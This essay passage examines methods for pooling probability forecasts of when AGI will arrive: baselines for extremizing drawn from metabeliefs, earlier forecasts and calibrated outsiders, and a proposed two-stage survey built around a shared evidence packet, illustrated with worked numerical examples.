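Peker and Wilkening (2024) use the same two answers to estimate the baseline, then extremize on the log-odds scale, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%. Their method relies on the fact that someone with no private evidence should expect the others to agree with them on average. The paper, *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, was published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025.

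Suppose forecasters who give AGI by the end of 2035 a 10% chance guess that the others average 15%, while those who give it 40% guess 30%. On a straight line through these two points, a forecaster at 20% would guess that the others also average 20%, so the estimated baseline is 20%. If the pool is 30%, extremizing from this baseline with d = 1.5 raises it to 36%, whereas extremizing from 50% would lower it to 22%.

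Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 908 tasks, mostly true-or-false science statements, with some questions about state capitals, art prices and American football. The average forecast was on the wrong side of 50% in 284 tasks, so extremizing from 50% made those forecasts worse. Extremizing from the estimated baseline made the forecast worse in 207 tasks. With d = 2.5, using the estimated baseline instead of 50% improved the average Brier score by 0.056.

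The improvement came mainly from the science and state-capital questions. Many people assume, for example, that a state's largest city is its capital, and a baseline can reveal this kind of shared error. On art and football, the two kinds of extremizing did about equally well. All the questions had answers that somebody already knew, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts of distant events. The method also doesn't estimate d, which Peker and Wilkening took from earlier research.

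More recent evidence suggests caution about choosing any pooling method by its past results. In the preregistered *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) compared methods that 129 research teams submitted for forecasts over six months. They conclude that the results challenge the "predictability of wisdom of the crowd forecast aggregation".

For AGI, a more immediate problem is that forecasters can often look up the crowd's forecast. If everyone on Metaculus gave the displayed Community Prediction as their guess about others' forecasts, the average guess would be almost the same as the average forecast. Pivoting would then change almost nothing, and Peker and Wilkening's baseline would be the pool itself, however much private evidence the forecasters had. A pooler would need to collect both the forecasts and the guesses on a new question before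 showing anyone the results.

The pooler can score these guesses as soon as the survey closes, without waiting for AGI. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) uses the guesses to weight individual forecasters. In Rilling's comparison, this method beat the minimal pivot on eleven of the twelve data sets.

### Mennen's two baselines

In a comment on Sevilla's post about extremizing, Alex Mennen suggested two ways to find a baseline without asking for guesses about others. The first is to use an earlier pooled forecast on the same question, and the second is to ask well-calibrated people who know little about the subject and have done little research. Sevilla liked both ideas and wanted to see the first tested on Metaculus data.

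An earlier forecast works as a baseline only if private evidence caused the change since then. For example, the Metaculus chance of AGI by November 2030 rose from about 35% to 50% in a year. Extremizing away from the earlier forecast with d = 1.73 raises the 50% to 61%. But forecasters saw new models and published time horizons during that year. If that public evidence explains the whole change, the forecast should stay at 50%.

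The method would also extrapolate the crowd's latest change of mind. In October 2025, it would have moved the Metaculus median even later, though the crowd reversed most of its earlier shift over the next year. A shorter interval would include less public news but also leave less time for new private evidence. Private evidence that forecasters already had at the earlier date is part of the baseline, so extremizing can't give it the extra weight it needs.

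Mennen's second baseline, the forecast of a well-calibrated outsider, can leave out evidence that all the specialists share. The outsider may never have seen METR's time-horizon chart or the main compute models. The whole gap between the specialists' forecasts and the outsider's may then come from published material, and extremizing would overcount it. The baseline can also include too much, because if the outsider looks up the Community Prediction, it will already contain some of the specialists' private evidence.

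Calibration training doesn't remove either problem. It helps people express their uncertainty accurately, but most of it uses questions that resolve soon, and it can't give outsiders the evidence they haven't seen.

### A two-stage forecast for AGI

A pooler could get a better baseline by deciding in advance what counts as shared evidence. This would take a survey with two forecasts from each person:

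1. The pooler writes one definition of AGI and assembles a packet of evidence, such as time-horizon data, compute trends, surveys and the best-known arguments on each side. Forecasters can add anything they think most of the others have seen.
2. Each forecaster gives a probability based on the packet alone, without seeing anyone else's answer, and guesses the others' average.
3. Each then gives a full forecast using everything they know, lists the private reasons for any change, and says how far each reason moved their odds.
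4. The pooler averages the packet forecasts in log-odds and adds each separate private reason once.

The table shows how this could work for AGI by the end of 2035, with invented numbers.

| Forecaster | Packet alone | Full forecast | Private reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 33% | Unpublished results at one company double the odds |
| B | 30% | 46% | The same results, heard from an employee, double the odds |
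| C | 40% | 25% | Unreported delays to data centres halve the odds |
| D | 15% | 15% | None |

Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 25% for the packet forecasts and 28% for the full ones. Adding every change to the packet forecast would give 40%, but that counts the unpublished results twice. Counting them once leaves one reason that doubles the odds and another that halves them, so the pooled forecast is 25% again. No extremizing factor chosen from the full forecasts alone could reliably produce this answer, because the answer depends on A and B having the same source.

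The packet forecasts also help the pooler separate differences in interpretation from differences in information. The four people's forecasts range from 15% to 40% on the same evidence, and the pooler should simply average them. To pool whole distributions, the pooler can ask each person for the probability that AGI arrives in each of several periods.

Some insiders couldn't explain their private reasons without revealing company secrets, but they could still name the source, which would be enough to spot most duplicates. Similar reasons from different companies are harder to handle because they may be correlated. If the correlation between two equally strong reasons is 0.5, the pooler should count them as one and a third reasons rather than two.

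### When people misjudge what they or others know

The two-stage method assumes that forecasters can set aside what they know when they read the packet. Someone who has seen impressive unpublished results may find a public trend chart more convincing because of them. Suppose half of the effect of ten forecasters' private evidence leaks into their packet forecasts. This halves the measured changes, and if all the evidence is independent, the pool multiplies the average effect of the private evidence by 5.5 instead of 10. If everything leaks, the pool equals the plain average of the full forecasts, so leakage makes the pool too cautious but no worse than ordinary pooling.

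Leaving shared evidence out of the packet is more dangerous. If an essay that everyone has read should multiply the odds by 1.5, and ten forecasters each include it in their private change, the pool applies that factor ten times and multiplies the odds by about 58. The list of reasons should show an essay that several people name, but not one that influenced them without their remembering it. A cautious pooler would therefore limit the total private change, or add only reasons that forecasters can identify.

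Forecasters may also stick too closely to their first answer, which would make the private changes too small. The pooler could check for this by asking a random half of the group for only a full forecast. As a second check, the pooler could give the packet to well-calibrated outsiders who have no private evidence. This would fix the main weakness of Mennen's second proposal if the outsiders understood the material well enough to forecast from it.

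Errors in forecasters' guesses about one another distort the pivoted pool. Suppose AGI forecasters average 30% but mistake the others for sceptics and guess that they average 20%. The minimal pivot raises the pool to 40% and the neutral pivot raises it to 50%, even if nobody has any private evidence. People who assume that everyone thinks as they do cause the opposite error. Their guesses match their forecasts, so pivoting leaves the pool unchanged even if they do have private evidence.

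Peker and Wilkening's baseline becomes very unstable in that second case. If a forecaster's guess about others rises by 0.95 points for each extra point in their own probability, adding one point to everyone's guess can move the estimated baseline from 20% to 40%. If the rise were 0.5 points, the same error would move it only from 20% to 22%. Packet forecasts measure the baseline more directly, so guesses about others are more useful for checking those forecasts than for replacing them.
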